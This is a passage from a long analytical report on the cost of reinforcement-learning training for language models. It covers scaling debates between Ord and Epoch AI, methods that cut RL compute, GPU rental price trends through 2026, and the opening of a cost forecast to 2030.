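Ord argues that early progress was rapid because the laboratories had been doing so little RL. If a developer raises RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute grows by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated that its RL compute had matched its pretraining compute with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL before further scaling became too expensive.

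He also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. This estimate is the weakest part of the argument. He assumes, partly based on research on board games, that 100 times more pretraining improves a model as much as 1,000 times more inference, and then uses OpenAI's charts to convert that increase in inference into an equivalent increase in RL.

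### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the figure of 10,000 is uncertain, because OpenAI left the absolute amounts of compute off its charts and the slopes depend on a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In the ScaleRL study's comparison of recipes, ScaleRL's performance curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the cost.

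The ScaleRL curve looks far steeper than Ord's. With a B of 1.92, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only about four times as much compute. But the curve then levels off at 0.61, whereas the scores in OpenAI's charts kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. One plausible explanation is that scores rise quickly and then level off under each training recipe, and the long, shallow line appears when a laboratory moves from one recipe to the next by using bigger batches, longer rollouts or harder tasks.

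Another objection is that the inefficiency of reinforcement learning may not explain the shallow slope. Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while a long rollout may provide only a single right-or-wrong grade. In an earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. But a constant inefficiency shifts the curve without changing its slope. If 999 of every 1,000 GPU-hours were wasted, reaching any given score would take 1,000 times as much compute, yet a tenfold increase in compute would still add the same number of points.

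The inefficiency flattens the slope only if it grows during training. It may, because models often write longer rollouts as they learn. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which would halve the slope. The objection therefore weakens Ord's explanation more than his observation. It also suggests a partial remedy, since developers can control the length of rollouts.

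Epoch AI and Ord disagree more deeply about what RL is for. Comparing RL with inference makes sense only for problems a model could solve by thinking longer. Epoch AI argues that RL also lets models complete tasks they could not manage before with any amount of inference. Ord partly agrees, since he credits RL with making much longer reasoning useful, but he argues that the user then has to pay for that reasoning every time.

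Researchers can test part of this claim by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is right. The results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that the trained model usually solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than the model they started with, despite doing better on a single attempt. On BoxNet, a planning task that the starting Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that RL made little difference to the larger models' success within 16 attempts.

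RL thus seems to expand a model's abilities most clearly on tasks that the starting model almost always fails. Ord thinks most of the benefit comes from the other way of using more inference, a single longer attempt, which these tests do not cover.

### What later models show

Results from newer models support Ord's account of the shape of the curve. Meta reported log-linear gains from more RL steps in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear progress over many thousands of steps, starting from a model that had never seen examples of reasoning and ending with one that scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. When gains are log-linear, each equal improvement takes several times more training than the one before.

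The same models are evidence against the idea that further RL could add little improvement. Microsoft's model did not learn by imitating other companies' models, so RL had to supply much of its reasoning ability. Developers also kept adding RL when it became the largest use of their training compute. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used 20 times more RL on the same base model for Composer 1.5, and that this took more compute than pretraining had.

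Muse Spark's training also suggests that better results don't always require longer answers. Meta rewarded the model for correct answers but penalised it for thinking too long. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later reached higher scores by writing more again. RL can therefore make a model cheaper to use as well as raise its best score.

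This is consistent with Ord's comparison, in which ten times more RL let a model match its predecessor with a third of the tokens. The extra training costs nine times the original RL bill and cuts running costs by two-thirds, so it pays for itself only if running costs would otherwise be at least 13.5 times the original RL bill. A company with millions of users could easily pass that threshold, while a small group that rarely runs its model would do better to have it use more tokens per answer.

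### Expensive progress and cheap catching up

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord is mainly describing the price of the next improvement at the frontier and Epoch AI that of an old one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate.

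There is less evidence on the cost of RL training itself, but the ScaleRL formula shows why the cost of reaching a fixed score should fall. Better algorithms reduce Cmid or raise A, and better open-weight models raise R0. Frontier laboratories benefit from the same improvements but use them to aim for higher scores, so their spending can keep growing.

Without the precision fix, for example, the recipe's score had a ceiling of 0.52, so no amount of compute would have raised it to 0.55. On the standard ScaleRL curve, a run that started from 0.30 would reach 0.55 in about 5,300 GPU-hours.

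Catching up also has limits. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and that models below some size may be unable to act as capable general agents. A newcomer that needs broader abilities may still have to train a large model and pay for the longer rollouts that come with harder tasks.

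## How fast are better methods cutting the compute needed?

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 report that a new method makes RL about twice as fast. A developer cannot combine all of these gains, because many of the methods reduce the same part of the compute and some papers compare against baselines that developers have already abandoned. Overall, better methods probably cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of two to three each year.

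That rate is for the same starting model, score and chips, so it excludes savings from cheaper chips and better starting models.

### Overlapping generation with training

Asynchronous systems such as PipelineRL generate rollouts and train at the same time, so some rollouts come from slightly outdated weights. These systems usually set a fixed limit on how many updates behind those weights can be (*DORA*, 2026).

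That limit is hard to set. According to *ReFlow* (2026), a tight limit leaves processors idle while the slowest rollouts finish, and a loose one can make training unstable because the model learns from attempts by a noticeably different version of itself. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu, 2025) avoided outdated weights by updating the generating machines at the start of every iteration, which roughly doubled throughput on one type of AI chip. On GPUs, the system was up to three times as fast as mainstream RL software, though that comparison also reflects every other difference between the programs.

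*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its RL and distillation. Asynchronous training removes idle time, which a developer can do only once, so a new method that is twice as fast as a synchronous baseline may save DeepSeek very little.

### Generating rollouts faster

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the probabilities of what the model writes. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. Generation became 1.54 times faster, but the whole training step became only 1.35 times faster, because generation had taken 72% of the step and the rest took as long as before.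 They give this limit on the gain:

speedup of the step ≤ 1 / (g / a + 1 − g)

Here g is generation's share of the step and a is the average number of tokens gained per check. In this test a was 2.77, which gives a limit of about 1.85. The measured gain was smaller because drafting and checking also take time. When the draft model proposed five tokens at a time instead of three, the large model accepted more of them, but generation became slower than with no draft model.

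Iso and colleagues also project a 2.5-fold speedup for a 235-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from a simulator. The speedups reported for other systems depend on what they are compared with. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports training 1.4 to 2.3 times faster than with the best existing systems, and 1.1 to 2.6 times faster than with ordinary speculative decoding.

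Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones also speeds up generation. *Jet-RL* (2026) puts the ideal speedup at a factor of two. In practice, *FP8-RL* (2026) found that generation became 10 to 20% faster for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 30 to 50% faster for mixture-of-experts models. If generation takes 70% of the time, the whole step becomes 7 to 13% faster for dense models and 19 to 30% faster for mixture-of-experts models.

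Using 8-bit numbers for generation alone also widens the mismatch between generating machines and trainers, a mismatch that lowered the ceiling in the ScaleRL study. *FP8-RL* found that a statistical correction was essential for keeping accuracy close to the 16-bit level. Earlier work described in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reduced the mismatch by using 8-bit numbers in training as well.

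### Skipping prompts that teach nothing

If a model solves a prompt with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that all the attempts get the same score, and so provide no training signal, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this chance is less than 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 38,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model's eight attempts at a problem were all right or all wrong for 51% of the problems. The DAPO recipe discards these uniform groups of attempts and generates replacements. Koyluoglu's method is designed to avoid generating uniform groups. It sorts the problems by how often the model solved them before training, and during training it updates its estimate of which difficulty levels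 produce mixed results. It reached about the same accuracy as DAPO with 64 rollouts per step instead of 137.

The advantage over choosing problems at random was less clear. Koyluoglu's method raised the best score from 41.6% to 42.9%, but random selection reached 40% with half as many rollouts. Sorting the problems also took eight attempts at each one, or about 304,000 rollouts, more than nine times as many as the largest main training run used. A developer can reuse the results in later runs, but a group that trains only once would use far more compute on sorting than it saved in training, unless it sorted only a small sample.

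The possible savings are larger for agents, because their rollouts take so long. In the *Selective Rollout* (2026) experiments, rollouts took about 95% of the training time, and about 40% of groups gave no signal because all their rollouts earned the same score. The method tries to predict these groups partway through and stop them. Even a perfect predictor that stopped them at the start would make training only about 1.6 times faster.

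### Choosing how many attempts to make

A developer with a fixed number of rollouts has to divide them among problems per batch, attempts per problem and training steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly but levelled off at a lower score. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the number of rollouts available, up to about 512 on easy problems and fewer on hard ones. The number of problems per batch mattered much less, as long as it was not extreme.

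The study gives no single figure for the speedup, because the compute saved depends on how poor the developer's choice of settings would otherwise have been. A setting that reaches a modest score with little compute can also be the wrong choice for reaching a high score.

The best way to divide rollouts between problems and attempts also depends on the other methods in use. With 128 rollouts per step, Koyluoglu's method did best with 32 problems and four attempts at each, while random selection did best with four problems and 32 attempts at each. When both used 32 problems, Koyluoglu's method won by 2.1 percentage points. It beat the best random-selection run by only 1.3 points, so more than a third of the 2.1-point gain came from running the baseline at a setting that didn't suit it.

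### Training a small add-on

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that full training usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it because it uses less memory. In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full training even with the smallest possible add-on to the model.

Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because RL provides little information. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. By the same reasoning, the lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though it did not test this.

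Hugging Face's software guide *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that of full fine-tuning. In RL, this saving applies only to the training pass. Training took 31 seconds of the 185-second step that Iso and colleagues measured, so LoRA would shorten the whole step by only about 6%.

LoRA may also do worse in very large runs. In supervised fine-tuning, it fell behind full training when batches were large. If the same happens in RL, LoRA could limit the gains from larger batches, which raised the performance ceiling in the ScaleRL study.

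### Distillation as a substitute for RL

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own rollouts and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one score per rollout.

The Qwen team reported that distillation outperformed RL with about a tenth of the GPU-hours, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*. From a similar fine-tuned starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation. Thinking Machines Lab ran its own version and reported a 9- to 30-fold compute saving, but this was relative to an extrapolated compute estimate for supervised fine-tuning, not to RL.

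*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) found that RL usually outperformed distillation at equal compute. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to code, RL reached 46.4% after 0.6 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), while distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7% after 68.7 exaFLOP. Students of outside teachers also tended to write increasingly long answers until they hit the length limit.

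Counting operations makes distillation look somewhat worse than it is, because a teacher can score a finished text quickly. But by Thinking Machines Lab's figures, that effect is only about a factor of two, too small to explain the result. It remains unclear why the Qwen team's experience was so different.

Liu and colleagues found one kind of teacher that worked consistently well, a copy of the student that had already been trained with RL. The original student matched this teacher's mathematics score after 0.2 exaFLOP of distillation, about a fiftieth of the 10.1 exaFLOP that RL had needed. However, the RL has to be done first. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training the teacher took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours and distilling from it took about 57, so the two stages together used more compute than RL alone.

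Distillation can still reduce total compute when a developer wants one model with several skills. Liu and colleagues trained separate specialists in mathematics and code, then distilled both into one student. This took 42% less compute than using RL on both subjects together, counting the specialists' training. With four subjects, the reduction was 32%.

A developer can also train a small model with RL and transfer the change to a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did this from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer took about four hours on eight A100s. Training the small model and transferring the change took less time in total than RL on the larger model, and gave a better result.

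Distillation may be far cheaper than RL for a group that can download a suitable teacher model. But most of that saving comes from copying an ability that someone else paid to create, so it doesn't count toward the rate at which RL methods improve.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Suppose a run takes 100 GPU-hours, 70 for generating rollouts and 30 for everything else. The developer adopts three methods that are each expected to halve generation time: 8-bit generation, speculative decoding, and a way of choosing prompts that needs half as many rollouts. Choosing better prompts reduces only the generation time, because the old system already discarded uninformative groups of rollouts before training on them.

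| Method added | Generation | Everything else | Total GPU-hours | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 100 | – |
| 8-bit generation | 35 | 30 | 65 | 1.5× |
| Speculative decoding | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 2.1× |
| Better choice of prompts | 8.75 | 30 | 38.75 | 2.6× |

The run becomes 2.6 times cheaper instead of eight times, and even instant generation would make it only 3.3 times cheaper. If the 8-bit rollouts also meant the model needed 20% more steps to reach the same score, the run would be only about 2.2 times cheaper.

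The measurements by Iso and colleagues show a similar overlap between methods in a real system. Their asynchronous test used 16 machines instead of eight, so a fair comparison has to count machine time. These figures assume that both tests used the same batch size:

| System | Machines | Seconds per step | Machine-seconds | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 8 | 185.3 | 1,482 | – |
| Synchronous, with speculative decoding | 8 | 137.4 | 1,099 | 1.35× |
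| Asynchronous | 16 | 75.0 | 1,200 | 1.24× |
| Asynchronous, with speculative decoding | 16 | 60.5 | 968 | 1.53× |

Asynchronous training made each step 2.5 times faster but cut the compute per step by a factor of only 1.24, because it used twice as many machines. Adding speculative decoding raised the total saving to a factor of 1.53. This is less than the product of the separate savings, 1.67, because asynchronous training had already hidden much of the generation time that speculative decoding would have saved.

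Poorly tuned baselines can also exaggerate gains. In one of Koyluoglu's settings, doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, lowered the score with random selection from 41.0% to 36.9%, below the untrained model's 37.5%. A paper that tested only the higher rate could make almost any alternative to random selection look good.

### What broader measures of progress cover

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year. Pretraining uses existing text, so this estimate excludes RL savings from faster rollouts or better-chosen prompts. RL for reasoning models is also a younger field, so developers may have had more easy savings to find.

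Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running models instead of training them. They selected the models that offered the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. Their summary figure of 5 to 10 times a year conceals a lot of uncertainty:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
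| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| Mock AIME exams (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× |

The interval for software engineering includes the possibility that prices did not fall. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose prices include less profit, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining price decline was about threefold a year. They define algorithmic progress broadly, to include better training data and the training of small models on the outputs of large ones.

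This measure leaves out the cost of training. A company can lower the price of running a model by spending more on RL so that a small model can do the work of a large one.

### A yearly rate for RL methods

The best comparison of the same result at two dates is between DAPO, published in March 2025, and Koyluoglu's method, published in November 2026. The newer method reached about the same accuracy with less than half as many rollouts. If generation took 70% of DAPO's time, this would reduce GPU-hours by a factor of about 1.6, ignoring the compute used to sort the problems. Combining asynchronous training with speculative decoding saved a factor of about 1.5. Multiplying the two savings gives a generous estimate of a 2.4-fold reduction over 20 months, or 1.7-fold a year.

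That calculation leaves out better update rules and fixes such as those in the ScaleRL study. It also leaves out better training tasks, which Epoch AI thinks account for a large part of recent progress in RL. So the full rate is probably higher than 1.7.

PocketRL's 10- to 25-fold saving over earlier models suggests a much faster rate. If PocketRL came about a year and a half after those models, the cost fell five- to ninefold a year. But some of that saving came from renting a cheap consumer card, and an AI agent searched specifically for a cheap way to train a model of this size.

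| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5× | High: about a 90% chance that the true rate is at least this fast |
| Central | 2.5× | Moderate: the true rate is about as likely to be higher as lower |
| High | 5× | Low: about a 10% chance that the true rate is at least this fast |

These probabilities are judgements, since no study has measured the rate directly. The low rate is more likely if most recent progress came from savings that developers can make only once, such as removing idle time. The high rate would probably require AI agents to keep finding large savings that also work beyond the tests on which they were found. Most of the evidence comes from training models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics or code, so all three estimates are less certain for large models and for agents that work on long tasks.

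## Is rented computing power getting cheaper?

The rent for an H100 fell by about half between the chip shortage of 2023 and the autumn of 2025, then rose again in 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour, but their rent went up even faster. In 2026, a group that rented its hardware could therefore lose much of what it saved through better training methods.

### Purchase price, rent and token price

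The purchase price of chips, the rent per GPU-hour and the price per token can move in opposite directions, although people often treat them as the same thing. Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions that year.

The purchase price of AI chips has the clearest downward trend. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Most of the gain came from switching to new chips. The H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's newer GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar.

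This trend is weak evidence of what renters pay. It covers the chip but not the rest of the server, and it stops at the end of 2025, before memory prices rose most steeply. Chip owners can also charge as much as renters are willing to pay, regardless of what the chip cost.

The price per token depends on rent and on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. If rent rises by 35% but better software and smaller models let the same chip produce five times as many tokens of the same quality, the cost per token falls by 73%. The rapid decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured in the price of a given benchmark score could therefore happen without any fall in rent. Multiplying the rate of that decline by the rate for RL methods would count the savings from faster generation twice.

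### H100 rent since 2023

The longest public price history comes from SemiAnalysis. The table below draws on its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines prices from across the market. On-demand customers pay by the hour with no commitment. The ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
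| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

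The midpoint rent for a one-year H100 contract fell by 43% in about two years, from $2.98 in late 2023 to $1.70. It then rose to $2.40 by April 2026, still about a fifth below where it started. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

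Later readings come from other sources and do not continue the same series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. By 28 November, the H100 price was $2.95 on a third measure, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

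### Why the indices disagree

The composite index hardly moved in early 2026, even though one-year contracts became much more expensive and on-demand machines sold out. SemiAnalysis explains that companies seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the machines fill up before the price goes up. This partly explains the flat index, because an advertised price can stay low when there is nothing left to rent.

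Some indices avoid this problem by counting only completed deals. The data firm Ornn does this, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). Other indices use advertised prices, which are easier to collect. Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, adjusted for differences between machines.

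A price index also depends on which sellers it covers. SemiAnalysis gives the most weight to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A draft method in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) leaves them out and uses 15 smaller providers, including neoclouds, which are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It also drops any provider whose average price moves by more than 33% between hourly readings, until that price is within 30% of the median for the others. This rule protects the index from typing errors, but in a real surge it could also exclude the first companies to raise their prices.

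The disagreement is much larger for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The investor Tunguz reports that its price on Ornn's index rose 114% in six weeks in spring 2026, from $2.31 to $4.95, while SemiAnalysis' composite for April was $3.68. A weekly "implied-price" benchmark put it at $9.52 on 28 November. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) distinguishes that benchmark from measures of spot and fixed-term rents, so the $9.52 figure does not show that the price nearly doubled after April.

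The length of the contract could explain much of the gap. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected the yearly revenue that data centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt, which makes it possible to convert this revenue into approximate hourly rents:

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per GPU-hour |
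|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years (IREN) | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| Five years (several companies) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |

By this rough conversion, $9.52 is a plausible rate for renting a Blackwell chip for a few months, and a customer who commits to five years pays less than half that rate.

### Why rents rose, and when new supply is due

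The main cause was demand for running models. SemiAnalysis points to image and video generators, open-weight models and, above all, agents that make many calls to a model to complete long tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. AI laboratories also renewed their contracts on older chips, which kept those chips from returning to the market. By spring, customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

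Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for conventional memory rose by about 90% in a single quarter at the start of 2026. Memory accounts for 40 to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. An H100 built in 2023 was made before memory prices rose, but its owner could still charge more for it because fewer new machines were competing with it.

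Matsuoka expects new memory factories to add meaningful capacity in 2027 and 2028, though the leadership of SK hynix, a major memory maker, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter is already growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Rents rose because demand grew even faster, so they could fall before the factories open if demand slows.

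Rents also have a long way to fall before owners would switch their machines off. Matsuoka gives a formula for the hourly cost of owning a chip:

hourly cost = purchase price ÷ hours in four years + electricity + operations

Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists an asking price of $40,555 per H100 in a new eight-GPU server, and $68,035 per B300, a Blackwell chip. With Matsuoka's allowances for electricity and operations, an H100 in constant use costs about $1.48 an hour to own and run, and a B300 about $2.34, excluding the building. In late November, the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and the B300 for $10.85. Once the owner has paid off an H100, running it costs about 32 cents an hour.

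Some of the shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. The outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to pass them on. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11. He expects US limits on Chinese companies' access to chips in Southeast Asia to free up more capacity for American customers.

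However, a few weeks of conflicting prices are not enough to establish a new trend. In the week to 28 November, the implied price of a B300 fell by 5.7%, but the price of a B200 rose by 4.7% and that of an H200 by 14.7%.

### Price per hour and price per operation

A chip that costs more per hour can still be cheaper for the work it does. Because the speed of generating rollouts depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, a useful measure for RL is the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from memory:

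cost per petabyte = rent per hour ÷ (memory speed × share of that speed achieved × 3.6)

Memory speed is in terabytes per second, and multiplying by 3.6 converts it to petabytes per hour. Matsuoka assumes that an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second and achieves 50% of that in practice, and that a B200 can read 8 terabytes per second and achieves 55%. Under these assumptions, a B200 does about 2.6 times as much of this work per hour, so it is cheaper to use if its rent is less than 2.6 times that of an H100.

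| Prices | Chip | Rent per hour | Petabytes per hour | Cost per petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, March–April 2026 | H100 | $2.80 | 6.0 | $0.46 |
| SemiAnalysis, March–April 2026 | B200 | $3.68 | 15.8 | $0.23 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | H100 | $2.95 | 6.0 | $0.49 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | H200 | $6.88 | 8.6 | $0.80 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | 15.8 | $0.60 |
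| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | 15.8 | $0.68 |

At the spring prices, the B200 cost 31% more per hour but half as much for the same work. At the November prices, it cost 3.2 times as much per hour and 23% more for the same work. The change of index may explain some of that reversal. The H200 figure is another reason for caution. The H200 rents for more than twice as much as the H100, but it has the same processor with larger and faster memory, which seems too small an improvement to justify the difference.

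Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* combines published speed measurements with spot rents from 1 September 2026, when the B200's rent was lower. If the chips were always busy, a million output tokens from a dense 70-billion-parameter model also cost less on a B200 ($0.16) than on an H100 ($0.26). For a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, the cheapest chip was the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, at $0.12 compared with $0.15 for the B200. The mixture-of-experts result is less certain because the speeds come from tests with different software.

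Older chips have less memory, which limits the models they can run. Matsuoka estimates that a 744-billion-parameter model needs about ten H100s or three GB300s just to hold its weights. At the November rental prices, ten H100s would cost $29.50 an hour and three GB300s would cost $32.55, using the B300's price for the GB300. But the H100s would have to pass far more data between machines, which slows them down.

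### What higher rent does to the cost of a run

Consider a run of 100,000 H100 GPU-hours, the size of the largest one in the ScaleRL study. At $2.74 an hour it costs $274,000. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract range rose by 35% between January and April 2026, and another rise of that size would have these effects:

| Change | GPU-hours | Rent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $2.74 | $274,000 |
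| Rent rises 35% | 100,000 | $3.70 | $370,000 |
| Rent rises 35%, methods become 1.35 times as efficient | 74,100 | $3.70 | $274,000 |
| Rent rises 35%, methods become 2.5 times as efficient | 40,000 | $3.70 | $148,000 |

The 35% rise in rent exactly cancels the 1.35-fold gain from speculative decoding in tests by Iso and colleagues. If methods improve 2.5-fold over a full year, the central estimate, the run still becomes 1.85 times cheaper. If rent rose by 114%, as it did for the B200 on Ornn's index, the same progress would make the run only 1.17 times cheaper.

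Between late 2023 and late 2025, falling prices for one-year contracts cut the cost of a training run by a factor of about 1.3 each year, even without better methods. A developer whose methods also cut costs 2.5-fold a year would have seen the total cost fall about 3.3-fold a year.

### What a small buyer faces

Small buyers rarely get the lowest prices, because those go to customers who commit for years. By Ornn's figures, an H100 on a five-year contract costs 60% as much per hour as on a one-month contract, and a one-year contract costs 86% as much. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left to rent, even for a cluster of 64, and that some large neoclouds no longer rented out single servers.

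A long contract can also be poor value for a group that needs only one run. Renting 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs about $1.32 million, with a typical 25% prepayment of $329,000. A 100,000-GPU-hour run on those machines would take 65 days. Unless the group could sublet them for the other ten months, it would pay for 5.6 times as many hours as it used. The same run would cost $353,000 at the advertised on-demand price of $3.53, if the group could find the machines. Paying a training host by the token avoids the commitment.

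Spot capacity, meaning spare machines that the owner can take back at short notice, is often cheaper. RL can cope with interruptions fairly well because each rollout is separate, so a developer who loses a machine loses only the rollouts in progress, provided they regularly save the model being trained. But spot prices follow demand, and in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon.

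Older chips are another option, though the shortage affected them too. Ornn reports that the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, and that their spot price rose by 20%. Prices on small marketplaces are much more volatile. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, the cheapest listing for one version of the A100 nearly doubled in a week in November, to 53 cents an hour.

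Consumer graphics cards are the cheapest to rent. In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed RTX 5090s from 14 cents an hour and older RTX 3090s from 4 cents. Such prices usually apply to a few machines and may not last, so the 65 cents an hour that Chung and Du assumed for PocketRL is a safer figure to budget with. These cards have too little memory for the largest models, and they work slowly when many are linked together. But for a run that fits on one card, changes in rental prices make little difference. If rent tripled, training PocketRL's 27-billion-parameter model would cost $72 instead of $24.

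## Where is the cost heading by 2030?

An RL run that costs $274,000 in late 2026 will probably cost a few thousand dollars by late 2030 if the starting model and target score stay the same, though anything from about $130 to $90,000 would be unsurprising. Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly methods will improve. Hardware prices matter less because competition limits how long rental prices can keep rising.

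### Three cases

The forecast takes today's cost and applies two yearly changes:

future cost = today's cost × (price change ÷ methods gain)^years

The price change is the factor by which the price of a fixed amount of compute changes each year. It is 1 if prices stay flat and 1.35 if they rise by 35%. The methods gain is the factor by which a year of progress reduces the compute a developer needs for the same result, so a gain of 1.5 cuts the compute by a third.

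The starting point is a run of 100,000 H100 GPU-hours at $2.74 an hour, the price EconoTimes reported for October 2026. All later figures exclude inflation.

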